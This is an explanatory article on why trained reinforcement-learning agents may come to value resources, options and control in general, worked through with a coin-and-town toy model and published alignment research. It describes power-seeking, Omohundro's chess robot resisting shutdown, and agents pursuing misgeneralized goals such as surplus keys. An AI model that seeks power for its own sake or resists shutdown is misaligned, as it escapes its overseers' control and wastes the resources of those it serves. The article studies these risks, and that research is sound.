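# Why trained agents may come to value resources, options and control in general

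## What does it mean for a trained agent to value resources or options?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring the results of what it does, without showing it the right answers. The program, called the agent, takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Researchers have trained robots to walk this way, with a reward at each moment proportional to forward motion. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes similar schemes for escaping mazes and collecting empty cans.

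Money, materials, options and influence over events help with nearly any task an agent might face. An agent that has earned reward in many different settings will usually have had some of these shortly beforehand. It may therefore come to treat them as good in general, even where they don't help it. Whether this happens depends on how agents learn and on what "value" means, since the word has a technical sense in reinforcement learning and several looser ones outside it.

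### Reward and value

Suppose an agent moves between towns and collects coins. Each town has one shop, where a coin buys a loaf of bread, but some of the shops are shut. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each loaf it buys and no reward for anything else, including picking up or holding coins.

The agent's way of behaving is its policy: for each situation, or state, the policy gives the probability of each possible action. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

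G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount rate) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a loaf two steps away adds 0.9 to the return.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there. What it can expect depends on how it behaves, so there are two numbers to keep apart. On-policy value is the expected return if the agent goes on behaving as it does now, mistakes included:

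vπ(s) = the average of G, starting in state s and following policy π

Optimal value is the expected return if every later choice is the best one available:

v∗(s) = the largest vπ(s) that any policy π achieves

Suppose the agent has one coin and stands at the gate of a town with an open shop, and its journey ends after one visit to the shop. If it always buys, its value is 1 in the shop and 0.9 at the gate. If it leaves without buying half the time, the values are 0.5 and 0.45, even though the coin and the shop are the same.

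The gap can be much wider than that. In a small grid that Sutton and Barto use as an exercise, one square gives the agent 10 points whenever it leaves. That square is worth 24.4 to an agent that plays perfectly and 8.8 to one that moves at random. The second value is below 10 because the random agent lands next on a square from which it will probably bump into the edge of the grid and lose points.

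Learning methods also differ in which of the two values they estimate. Sutton and Barto compare two methods on a grid with a cliff along one side, where a fall loses 100 points and any other step loses 1. Both agents act at random one time in ten. Q-learning estimates optimal value and learns the shortest route, along the cliff edge, so its agent occasionally falls off. Sarsa estimates on-policy value, which takes the random moves into account, so it learns a longer route away from the edge and scores better during training.

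An agent does not start out with any of these numbers. It has to estimate them, and a common method is to correct an earlier estimate by a later one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate for a state, s′ is the next state, R is the reward received on the way, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. On its first journey the agent buys a loaf, and the estimate for being in the shop with a coin rises from 0 to 0.5. The gate's estimate stays at zero because the shop's estimate was still zero when the agent walked in. On the second journey the gate's estimate rises to 0.225 and the shop's to 0.75. If the agent keeps buying, the estimates approach 0.9 and 1. If the journey began one step earlier, the estimate for picking up the coin would rise too, although the agent never receives a reward at the gate or by the roadside.

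A table with one entry per state is enough for a handful of towns. It is hopeless for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states. Agents in large worlds use function approximation, which means that they compute values from shared features:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

Each x is a feature of the state, such as the number of coins held, and each w is a weight that the agent learns. (A neural network also estimates value from features, but it forms them during training.) Learning in one town now changes the estimate for every other town that shares the feature. Suppose the weight on coins has reached 0.9 after long training in towns with open shops. If the agent then arrives with one coin in a town it has never visited, where the shop is shut, its estimate still includes 0.9 for the coin.

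If the agent can carry its coin on to an open town, the coin still has a use, and the estimate of 0.9 is only somewhat too high. If the journey ends here, the agent cannot use the coin to get a loaf. The 0.9 is then leftover value, which is value assigned to a feature in a situation where that feature cannot lead to reward.

Sutton and Barto write that "without rewards there could be no values" and that the only purpose of estimating values is to get more reward. Yet in most of the methods they describe, the agent picks its actions by value. They advise designers to reward a chess program for winning and never for capturing pieces, since the program might otherwise capture pieces and lose the game. Even then, the program's value estimate can still favor captures, because the program has to build that estimate from whatever tends to come before a win.

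### Resources, options and control

A resource is a stock that the agent can spend or use to obtain reward, such as a coin. An option is an outcome that the agent could still bring about, such as reaching a second market through an unlocked door. (Reinforcement learning also uses "option" in a different, technical sense, for an action that takes several steps.) Control is the degree to which the agent's choice of action changes what happens.

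Resources, options and control are different, though people often conflate them because money buys options, and options are worth little to someone whose actions have no effect. An agent with plenty of money in a walled town where the shop is shut has a resource but nothing to do with it. An agent with no money and three unlocked doors has options. If a strong wind blows that agent through a random door half the time, whichever door it picks, the same doors are open but it has less control. An agent can also have complete control over something that makes no difference to any reward, such as a lamp that goes on and off at its touch. Empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how many distinguishable futures an agent's actions can produce, would count control of the lamp, while a measure based on loaves of bread would not.

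A finding about coins may not apply to doors or lamps, because an agent could learn to value one of them and be indifferent to the rest.

### Means that serve almost any goal

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because it leads to reward. For example, Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot gets 1 point for each can, loses 3 for running out of battery, and gets nothing for recharging. In the equation for the robot's optimal value, the value of recharging is the discount factor γ times the value of having a full battery, so recharging would be worth nothing if a full battery led to no reward.

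Some things have instrumental value for a great many goals, and an old argument about advanced AI is based on this observation. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. It will also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal, including chess.

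Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides resources, he discusses survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking and better technology. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return even though doing so serves most people's goals.

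The same intuition works for options. On the podcast AXRP, the researcher Alex Turner explained that an agent's ability to do one thing often goes along with its ability to do another: if it dies it can do neither, and if it gets faster it can probably do both better. (Turner and colleagues turned this into a formal measure called POWER, roughly a state's average optimal value over many possible reward functions.)

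In Bostrom's version of the argument, the value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them, a limit that people who cite him sometimes forget. An agent that can't easily acquire or convert resources may not benefit from collecting more. In the standard models, information that could never change a decision has no value. Bostrom illustrates this dependence on use with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

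Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Concluding that agents would disempower humanity for the sake of power requires a further claim about how far they would go, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to establish it.

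An agent may not pursue something that is useful to it. If it learns from shared features, it may also pursue something that is of no use to it. The agents Omohundro and Bostrom describe work out their means from their ends, so they would leave a coin in the road once they saw that there was nothing to buy. A trained agent may pick up the coin without any such reasoning, because it has learned to put a positive weight on coins.

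### What "it values coins" could mean

The claim that the agent values coins might mean that its internal value estimate rises with the number of coins it holds. This estimate is accurate in a town with an open shop. It need not show up in the agent's behaviour, since some agents use value estimates only during training and choose their actions with a separate policy.

The observer might instead mean that the agent gives up points to get coins. If a coin lies off the road and fetching it loses the agent 0.15 points, an agent that makes the detour is doing more than one that picks up whatever lies in its path. But an agent can do this without estimating values. Sutton and Barto note that evolutionary methods, which keep the best-scoring policies and vary them, never estimate values, and such a method could easily produce an agent that walks towards coins. The detour isn't necessarily a mistake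 either. If nine towns in ten have had open shops, a coin in an unfamiliar town is worth about 0.81 points on average, far more than the 0.15 lost in fetching it. The agent may lose points in this particular town and still have guessed sensibly.

The observer might instead mean that the agent keeps collecting coins after it has learned that they are useless. Suppose the agent keeps a separate estimate of a coin's value in shut towns, which starts at the 0.9 it learned elsewhere, and that every journey to a shut town ends there. Each detour for a coin loses 0.15 points, and each coin that buys nothing halves the estimate, to 0.45, then 0.225, then about 0.11. The agent stops after the third detour, because the estimate is now below 0.15. It has lost 0.45 points finding out that the coins are useless. If another agent with the same history still leaves the road for coins on its hundredth visit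 to a shut town, only that agent has a context-free want, which is a tendency to pursue a resource, an option or control that persists after ample evidence that it is useless in that situation. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

The hundredth visit is evidence about what the agent values only if the agent can tell that the shop is shut. If shut towns look like open ones from the road, a coin is worth its average value over both, and fetching it may be the right choice. An agent that acts at random one time in ten, as many do in training, will also sometimes leave the road by chance.

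*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that shows how easily the last two senses can be confused. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key, and during training there were more boxes than keys. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys even though it could no longer use most of them. The test, as the paper describes it, doesn't show whether the agent would still have done this after long training in environments with plenty of spare keys.

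The two agents in the shut town made the same first detour for the same reason, so an observer who saw only that visit could not have told them apart. Both had learned to value coins, open doors and control because these had led to reward in many places. In one agent, that value fades where these things stop being useful, while the other keeps pursuing them regardless. The question for any trained agent, animal or person is which of the two it resembles.

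## Why would learned value collect on features that many rewarding situations share?

An agent that has only ever visited towns with open shops could have learned to value coins, or to value coins that it can spend. Its rewards would have been the same in either case. The argument that it will learn to value coins as such, or at least partly so, runs in five steps:

1. Resources come before reward in many of the situations in which the agent trains.
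2. The agent uses the same weights to estimate value in all of these situations.
3. Fitting the estimates to the rewards puts weight on the resource itself.
4. That weight still counts in situations where the resource has no use.
5. The agent chooses its actions by the estimate.

An agent learns to value a resource only if reward is more common with it than without it. Air, for example, is present whether or not the agent gets a reward, so it doesn't help predict reward. Shared weights let the agent combine experience from thousands of towns into one estimate of what a coin is worth. Without them, it would have only its starting estimate in an unfamiliar town.

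The claim about fitting is the easiest to doubt, because a weight on "coins in a town with an open shop" would fit the same rewards. A weight on coins alone can affect the agent's estimate in a town where the shop is shut only if the agent also recognises the coins there as coins. The last step fails for agents that use value estimates only during training.

### Published versions of the argument

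Ngo and colleagues expect that, other things being equal, a network is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real tasks require the agent to acquire resources, so training could reinforce that goal repeatedly. They accept that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations, though some might remain. The link between resources and reward could plausibly remain, because money helps in most tasks while details like wall colour change from one task to the next.

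In an endnote, they add that acquiring resources is also one of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals, and that this is no coincidence. Whatever contributed to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful after training, for roughly the same reasons, so an agent that pursues resources in an unfamiliar situation will often be right to do so.

According to another endnote, the correlation needn't be perfect, because a network might learn a goal together with narrow exceptions for the few cases where pursuing it isn't rewarded. An exception for shut towns would remove the leftover value, but training might not teach it. Ngo and colleagues suggest this could happen because a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent. Their example is InstructGPT, a language model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed instructions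 in French. By the same reasoning, "get coins" is simpler than "get coins where the shops are open".

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the process by which a means becomes an end "intrinsification." People want money at first because it buys things, but because buying things they want produces a reward signal in the brain, they may over time come to want money for itself. The paper suggests that an AI system could similarly come to value for their own sake conditions that often coincide with achieving its goals.

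Turner gives a longer version of the argument, with six premises, about AI systems that act for a user. First, people will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and autonomously. Second, this will reinforce whatever behaviour completes tasks, and that behaviour will generalise. Third, many tasks involve seeking power. Fourth, the systems will complete those tasks by seeking it. Fifth, training will therefore repeatedly reinforce actions that seek power. Sixth, the parts of the network strengthened by training will probably favour power for the system's own sake, not only for the user's benefit. Turner concludes that the system will probably seek power for itself when it can.

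This version doesn't require a value estimate, since the reinforcement could act directly on behaviour. The first five premises could be true of a system that obtains access to a computer, uses it for the task and then gives it up. The sixth premise rules that system out, but Turner himself notes that rewarding actions like obtaining access might strengthen either the motive to seek power for the task or the motive to seek it for its own sake. The choice between these motives is the same as the choice between "coins in open towns" and "coins".

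### Fitting a value to coins

A small example shows when fitting puts weight on the coins themselves. Suppose each coin is truly worth 1 in a town with an open shop and 0 in a town with a shut one, ignoring discounting for now. The agent uses least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

Start with an agent whose only feature is the number of coins it holds, so that V = w × coins. Nine towns in ten are open, and the agent brings one coin to each. The average squared error is

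0.9(w − 1)² + 0.1w²

which is smallest at w = 0.9. The agent therefore values a coin at 0.9 everywhere, which is slightly too low in open towns and far too high in shut ones. More experience of the same kind won't change this, because the agent can't tell the two kinds of town apart.

The weight also depends on how many coins the agent has in each town. Suppose it brings one coin to each of nine open towns and three coins to one shut town, perhaps because it has had nowhere to spend them. Because errors are squared, the larger error in the shut town counts for more, and the best weight drops to 0.5.

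It helps surprisingly little to give the agent a separate feature for whether the shop is open, if the estimate can only add the two features together:

V = w₁ × coins + w₂ × open

Suppose the agent has one coin in half of the towns and none in the other half, whether or not the shop is open. The best weights are then about 0.82 on coins and 0.09 on the open shop. One of the agent's features shows whether the shop is open, but the agent still values a coin at 0.82 when the shop is shut, because a weighted sum can't make the value of a coin depend on the shop.

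A feature that multiplies the two solves the problem:

V = w₁ × coins + w₂ × (coins × open)

A coin is now worth w₁ in a shut town and w₁ + w₂ in an open one. If the training data include some shut towns, the best weights are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which make the estimate right everywhere and the leftover value 0. This is true even if only one town in a thousand is shut, although learning these weights would take longer.

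Suppose the agent has this feature but has never seen a shut town. In its experience "coins × open" always equals "coins", so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the rewards. It could put all the weight on coins or all of it on the product, and its estimates so far would be perfect either way. The leftover value would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Which of these the agent ends up with depends on how it learns. Gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the weight's feature. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical adjustments, because the two features have been equal in every town. Both stop at 0.5, so a coin in a shut town has a leftover value of 0.5. More generally, Lafon and Thomas (2024) prove in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* that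 when the data leave many sets of weights equally good, gradient descent from zero with small enough steps reaches the set with the smallest sum of squares. Here that sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, whereas putting everything on one feature gives 1.

The figure of one half depends on the starting point, however. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) notes that gradient descent from an arbitrary start converges to an arbitrary solution. For example, an agent might learn to value coins at 1 before it could recognise a shut shop. Its estimates in open towns would already be correct, so further training there would produce no error and no adjustment, and the leftover value would stay at 1.

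The leftover value also depends on the size of each feature. If the product feature is 2 for one coin in an open town, the leftover value falls to 0.2, and if it is 0.5, the leftover value rises to 0.8. The training method matters too. Many networks train with methods such as Adam, which set a separate step size for each weight. *Blockwise Adaptivity* (2019) reports that these methods tend towards a different solution, in which the largest weight is small. With the product feature at 2, that solution makes each weight a third, so the leftover value is 0.33 instead of the 0.2 that plain gradient descent gives.

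A real network has many features that might coincide in this way, such as coins in daylight or coins near a road. Suppose ten features all equalled the number of coins throughout training, so gradient descent from zero gave each a weight of 0.1. If a shut shop switches off one of them, the other nine still give each coin a value of 0.9. A town that is unfamiliar in many respects would switch off more features and leave each coin with less value.

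Value is left over once the fitting is complete only if the estimate can't combine the resource with the condition that makes it useful, or if training never separated the two. Resources often coming before reward isn't enough. Varied training makes resources stand out as useful in general, but it is also more likely to include cases where they are useless. Designers may not include many such cases, since they have little reason to build a task around useless coins. A single task can't settle whether training on many tasks produces one general measure of power.

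### How far networks share what they learn

The agent in the coin example shares its weights by design. A neural network could in principle share much less, and temporal-difference learning, which corrects an earlier estimate using a later one, seems to push networks toward sharing less.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured how an update at one moment of an Atari game changed a network's errors at nearby moments. When the network learned from fixed targets, such as the estimates of an already trained agent, an update also improved the neighbouring estimates. With ordinary temporal-difference training, this effect was more than ten times smaller and faded faster. They suspect this is because the network learns from its own changing estimates.

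In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) measured how updating a network's estimate for one situation changed its estimates for many others. A network with a single weight would change everywhere in the same way, while a lookup table would change only the updated entry. In games with frequent rewards, networks that learned values by temporal differences came to resemble lookup tables. In networks whose training adjusted the policy directly, an update in one situation had a large effect on behaviour in others.

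For the coin collector, leftover value could therefore be much smaller than the example suggests. The studies don't settle the matter, since they mostly measured sharing between moments of games the network was already training on, and a coin in a new town is a different case. A habit of fetching coins might also spread through the policy even where the value estimate stays local. Lyle and colleagues also trained fresh networks to copy the behaviour of finished agents, and in several games the copies did better than the originals on new levels. If copying makes useful habits spread further, it might do the same for useless ones.

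### When leftover value changes behaviour

An agent with three coins in a shut town may overestimate its prospects by 1.5 points and still behave perfectly. If it keeps all three coins whichever road it takes, the error raises every estimate equally and doesn't change its choice of road. Wiewiora (2011) points out in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that nearly all the policies researchers use depend on the differences between estimates, not their absolute size.

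The error matters when the actions lead to different numbers of coins. With a leftover value of 0.5, the agent will lose 0.15 points on a detour to fetch a coin that it can't use. It will also hold on to coins when it should spend them. Suppose a ferryman in the shut town offers a piece of fruit, worth 0.3 points, for one coin. The agent should accept, since the coin is useless there, but it refuses because it values the coin at 0.5.

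If the agent keeps learning, it corrects these mistakes. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.5 on each feature, and each experience removes half of the error it reveals. One coin that buys nothing in a shut town cuts the weight on coins to 0.25. The estimate in open towns is then 0.75, which is too low, so the next few open shops raise the weights to 0.375 for coins and 0.625 for the product. Each further round of one shut town and several open ones removes another quarter of the weight on coins. After five wasted detours the weight is about 0.12, which is less than a detour loses, and the agent stops. An agent with a separate estimate for shut towns, also starting at 0.5, would have stopped after two, so sharing weights slows the correction as well as creating the error.

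The remaining 0.12 may never disappear, because the agent no longer fetches coins in shut towns and so gets no more evidence about them there. This does no harm as long as fetching a coin loses more than 0.12 points. An agent can therefore have some leftover value without a context-free want.

This correction requires the weights to keep changing. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that an AI system stops training once it is in use, and they note that this is common practice. An agent whose weights were frozen after training only in open towns could make the same detour on its hundredth visit to a shut town as on its first. The repetition would be little evidence about whether it has a context-free want, because it couldn't have learned from the earlier visits. Even if training continues, the correction can come too late. Ngo and colleagues mention an agent that learned to chop trees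 and cut them all down before it learned to leave some standing so that more would grow.

### Mistaken estimates and mistaken rewards

People who say that an agent "values resources for their own sake" may also mean that the reward itself includes resources. Such an agent and one that has only learned to value resources can behave identically in a single shut town, but their behavior differs when they stay longer.

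Bring back the discount rate of 0.9, and suppose that the agent stands in a shut town with a coin and an estimate of 0.5. It waits one step and receives nothing. Its estimate for the next moment is also 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.45, so it has an error of 0.05 to correct. If it corrects half of each error, every step of waiting takes 5% off the estimate, which falls below 0.25 after 14 steps. Waiting is evidence against the coin, because the reward that the estimate predicted hasn't come. (Without discounting, waiting would teach the agent nothing, since the estimates for this moment and the next would agree. The correction would have to wait until the journey ended without a loaf.)

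Now suppose a designer gives the agent 0.05 points for each step it holds a coin. Holding the coin forever is worth 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + …, or 0.5. The agent's estimate is the same as before, but this time it is correct, and waiting won't lower it. If the designer gives 0.2 points a step, holding a coin is worth 2 and a loaf is worth 1, so the agent won't spend its coin even in an open shop.

A designer can reward picking up coins without this effect by subtracting a little reward on each step the agent holds them. Wiewiora describes a scheme by Ng, Harada and Russell in which the designer picks a number Φ for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 0.5 when the agent holds a coin and 0 when it doesn't, the agent receives 0.45 for picking up a coin and loses 0.05 on each step that it keeps it, so the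 discounted total for holding the coin forever is zero. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

Wiewiora proved that an agent with this bonus makes the same updates, given the same experiences, as an agent with no bonus whose estimates start 0.5 higher wherever it holds a coin. An inflated starting estimate therefore has the same effect as a bonus that the agent gives back as it waits. The match is less close in practice. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for identical effects on learning unrealistically strict, and Wiewiora's proof covers tables of estimates, where correcting one entry doesn't change the others.

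Designers don't usually set out to pay an agent for holding coins, but the payment can get in by accident. Many systems learn their reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour, and people choose partly by what they expect to happen after the clip ends. The consequences are the subject of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They say that a learned reward function conflates reward and value when, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

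(1 − β)r + βV∗

where r is the reward that the person really cares about, V∗ is the optimal value (measured relative to the average reward), and β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of mixing.

Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a halfway state with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal with a reward of M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds on each step with a small probability ε. From the halfway state it can stay or go on to the goal, which returns it to the common state.

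Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward function gives 1 point for the halfway state, where the true reward is −1. Under this function, a full round earns about 0.21 per step, but standing still halfway earns 1. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.06 is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has the same result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

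The trap requires a rewarding state that the agent can't revisit often and a valuable but unrewarding state where it can stay as long as it likes. Holding a stock of resources is a good example of the unrewarding state, since an agent can often do so indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also show how much one common method of learning rewards mixes reward with value. The method assumes that people choose between clips by the reward within each clip. If the clips show single steps from the same starting point and people actually choose by the value of where each step leads, the method learns the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

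Marklund and colleagues find a real case in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and that real reward functions are unlikely to match their definition exactly.

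An observer who saw only the agent on the ladder could attribute its behaviour to a value estimate that training hadn't yet corrected. In that case, more training with the same reward should get it off the ladder, whereas an agent rewarded for being there would only learn to stay more reliably.

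## Does training on many tasks push a network towards one general measure of power?

For an agent that had seen only open shops, gradient descent starting from zero split a coin's value equally between a weight on coins in general and a weight on coins in open towns. Training on more tasks favours the general weight, because it helps the agent in every town, while a weight tied to one town helps only there.

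### Coins in many towns

Treat each town as a separate task. The agent has one feature for the number of coins it holds, plus one feature per town, which equals the number of coins while the agent is in that town and 0 everywhere else:

V = w₀ × coins + w₁ × (coins × town 1) + w₂ × (coins × town 2) + …

Suppose the agent trains in k towns and a coin is worth 1 in all of them, again ignoring discounting. Its estimate of a coin's value is w₀ + w₁ in town 1, w₀ + w₂ in town 2, and so on. The weights fit the rewards perfectly whenever each of these sums is 1. The agent could learn w₀ = 1 and leave the other weights at 0, or leave w₀ at 0 and learn a weight of 1 for each town separately.

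Gradient descent from zero ends up in between. An error in town 1 moves w₀ and w₁ by the same amount, and an error in town 2 does the same to w₀ and w₂. Since w₀ receives every town's adjustments, it always equals the sum of the town weights. Once the estimates are right, each town weight is 1 − w₀, so w₀ = k(1 − w₀), which gives

w₀ = k/(k + 1)

With one town, the shared weight is 0.5. With nine towns, it is 0.9, and each town's own weight is only 0.1. A town the agent has never visited has no weight of its own yet, so the agent values a coin there at 0.9.

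As before, these are the weights with the smallest sum of squares. The sum is 9 for nine separate town weights of 1, 1 for a single shared weight of 1, and 0.9 for the mixture. Sharing reduces the sum by more when there are more towns.

Now let the agent also train in m towns where coins buy nothing. The same reasoning gives

w₀ = k/(k + m + 1)

or 0.47 for nine useful towns and nine useless ones. In each useless town the agent learns a town weight of −0.47, which cancels the shared weight, so its estimate there is exactly 0. A test in any of the eighteen familiar towns would find no leftover value. In a nineteenth town, the agent would value a coin at 0.47 even if the shop were shut, and would make the detour that loses it 0.15 points.

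*Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009) gave language-processing programs one general copy of every feature and one copy for each kind of text. "The" is a determiner in every kind of text, so the general copy can hold its weight. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and a noun in reviews of computer hardware, so it needs separate weights. The method did as well as or better than other methods on most of the tasks, but poorly on eight sections of one collection of texts. In one section it got 4.89% of labels wrong, against 3.14% for a program trained on all the data pooled together. Daumé guessed that these sections were too similar for separate copies to help.

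### The condition generalises too

An agent that has features only for individual towns has to learn each shut shop as a separate exception. Suppose it can also see whether a shop is shut, and so has one more feature, "coins × shut", with a weight s that all the shut towns share. The weight s collects the adjustments from every shut town, just as w₀ collects them from every town. Working through the sums gives

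w₀ = k/(k + 1 + m/(m + 1)) and w₀ + s = w₀/(m + 1)

With nine towns of each kind, w₀ is 0.83 and s is −0.74. The agent values a coin at 0.83 in a new open town and at 0.08 in a new shut one, where it no longer leaves the road to fetch the coin. The same pressure that leads the agent to value coins in new towns also leads it to value them much less when those towns are shut.

The condition carries over to new towns better when the agent has seen more shut towns. After nine open towns and one shut one, the agent still gives a coin in a new shut town a value of 0.43. It needs to see five shut towns before that value drops to 0.14, just under the reward it would lose by taking the detour.

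This complicates the suggestion by Ngo and colleagues that unrestricted goals may be simpler, which seems right only while training contains no exceptions. With nine exceptions, the sum of the squared weights is 4.7 if the agent must store each exception separately and 1.6 if it can use the shared condition, so the same preference for small weights now favours "get coins unless the shop is shut".

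The sums assume that training continues until the fit is perfect, in which case it doesn't matter how rarely the agent visits a shut town. Real training stops earlier. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that if the situations that separate the right goal from the wrong one are rare enough, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still come within the margin of error that training tolerates. They also tested this in small mazes. In one experiment, which resembled Langosco and colleagues' test with keys and boxes, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests, and all test levels were of the rarer kind. With ordinary training, the agent collected too many keys unless the rarer kind made up at least about 10% of the training levels. In another experiment, the agent could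 mistakenly learn to look for a dish instead of the cheese that usually lay on it, and 1% of levels separating the two goals was enough to prevent this.

A designer can raise the share of exceptions without knowing what the wrong goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that replay the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and these generally worked even when exceptions were much rarer. In the key maze, however, one such method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's best score so far, which was often too low on levels with few chests because the agent seldom did well on them by chance.

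### Why the inherited value is a reasonable first guess

Valuing a coin at 0.9 or 0.47 in an unfamiliar town isn't an error in itself. The formula k/(k + m + 1) is the average value of a coin over all the towns the agent knows, plus one imaginary town where it is worth nothing. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success from past results, gives almost the same values, 0.91 after nine open towns out of nine and 0.5 after nine out of eighteen.

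Suppose the agent knows nine open towns, every new town it reaches turns out to be shut, and it can't tell this from the road. It makes the detour in town after town, but its estimate of a coin's value keeps falling, provided that it keeps practising in the old towns, and drops below 0.15 after the 51st shut town. The agent then gives up, almost exactly when it should, because nine of its sixty towns have been open, so a coin is worth 0.15 on average and fetching one only breaks even. To an observer, the detours before that point might look like a context-free want.

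How good the guess is depends on how closely the new town resembles the old ones. *Gap Minimization for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer* (2022) analyses learning with one general weight plus one weight per task. Its main result on this method is that it works when the tasks are similar, meaning that a single model for all of them does about as well as a separate model for each. If an agent trains in prosperous towns and then enters a besieged one, its average no longer applies. The average also covers only the tasks the agent has met, whereas POWER averages over many goals it might have had.

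### Do networks behave like the sums?

Some theory supports treating a neural network like the coin agent. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2019) shows that a sufficiently wide network stays close to a linear approximation of itself while it learns by temporal differences. But a network in this condition hardly changes its features, so the result leaves open whether a network would form a shared feature for coins, which is part of the question.

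The preference for small weights is also less certain in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fitting. *DR3* (2021) studies networks in which many settings of the weights satisfy the temporal-difference equations equally well, and derives which of these settings the learning method itself favours. They need not be the ones with the smallest weights. This problem does not arise in the coin example because the loaf arrives in one step, so the agent learns directly from the reward and not from its own estimates of future reward.

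The broader claim is that networks are biased towards simple functions of any kind. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, who argued that networks generalise because far more settings of their parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones. If so, a network that has to fit many tasks should tend to find whatever they have in common. An experiment on very small networks loosely fits this idea. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once and counted the different explanations that fitted each network's internal workings. The count fell as the number of tasks rose to four, after which the changes were not statistically significant. The fall means that the tasks constrained the solution, but not that they shared it.

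### What multi-task networks share

For larger agents, the evidence is recent and indirect. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) examined a value network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards one of several species. The network has an extra input for each species to show which one is the target. For each task, they switched off as many weights as they could while keeping the value estimates close to the original. Of the weights that remained in use, about 98% were used for every task and only about 1.5% for a single one. About 85% of those single-task weights carried the information about the target into the network. The figures were similar for a simpler network that collected coloured objects in a grid.

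This looks much like the coin agent, which had a large shared weight and small corrections. But the tasks were nearly identical apart from the target, and most of what they share must be recognising objects and moving towards them, so the overlap is weak evidence of shared value. The percentages also depend on how aggressively the method prunes, because gentler pruning would leave more weights active in every task and count them as shared. The full underwater network was also mediocre at all of its tasks, so its pruned versions had little performance to lose.

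The results differ when the tasks have less in common. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, and identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most for each of four tasks: answering questions about images, reading text in images, captioning and retrieval. Most of these neurons were critical to only one task, and far fewer were critical to all four. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a network can share most of its processing across tasks and still rely on different neurons for the decisive part of each.

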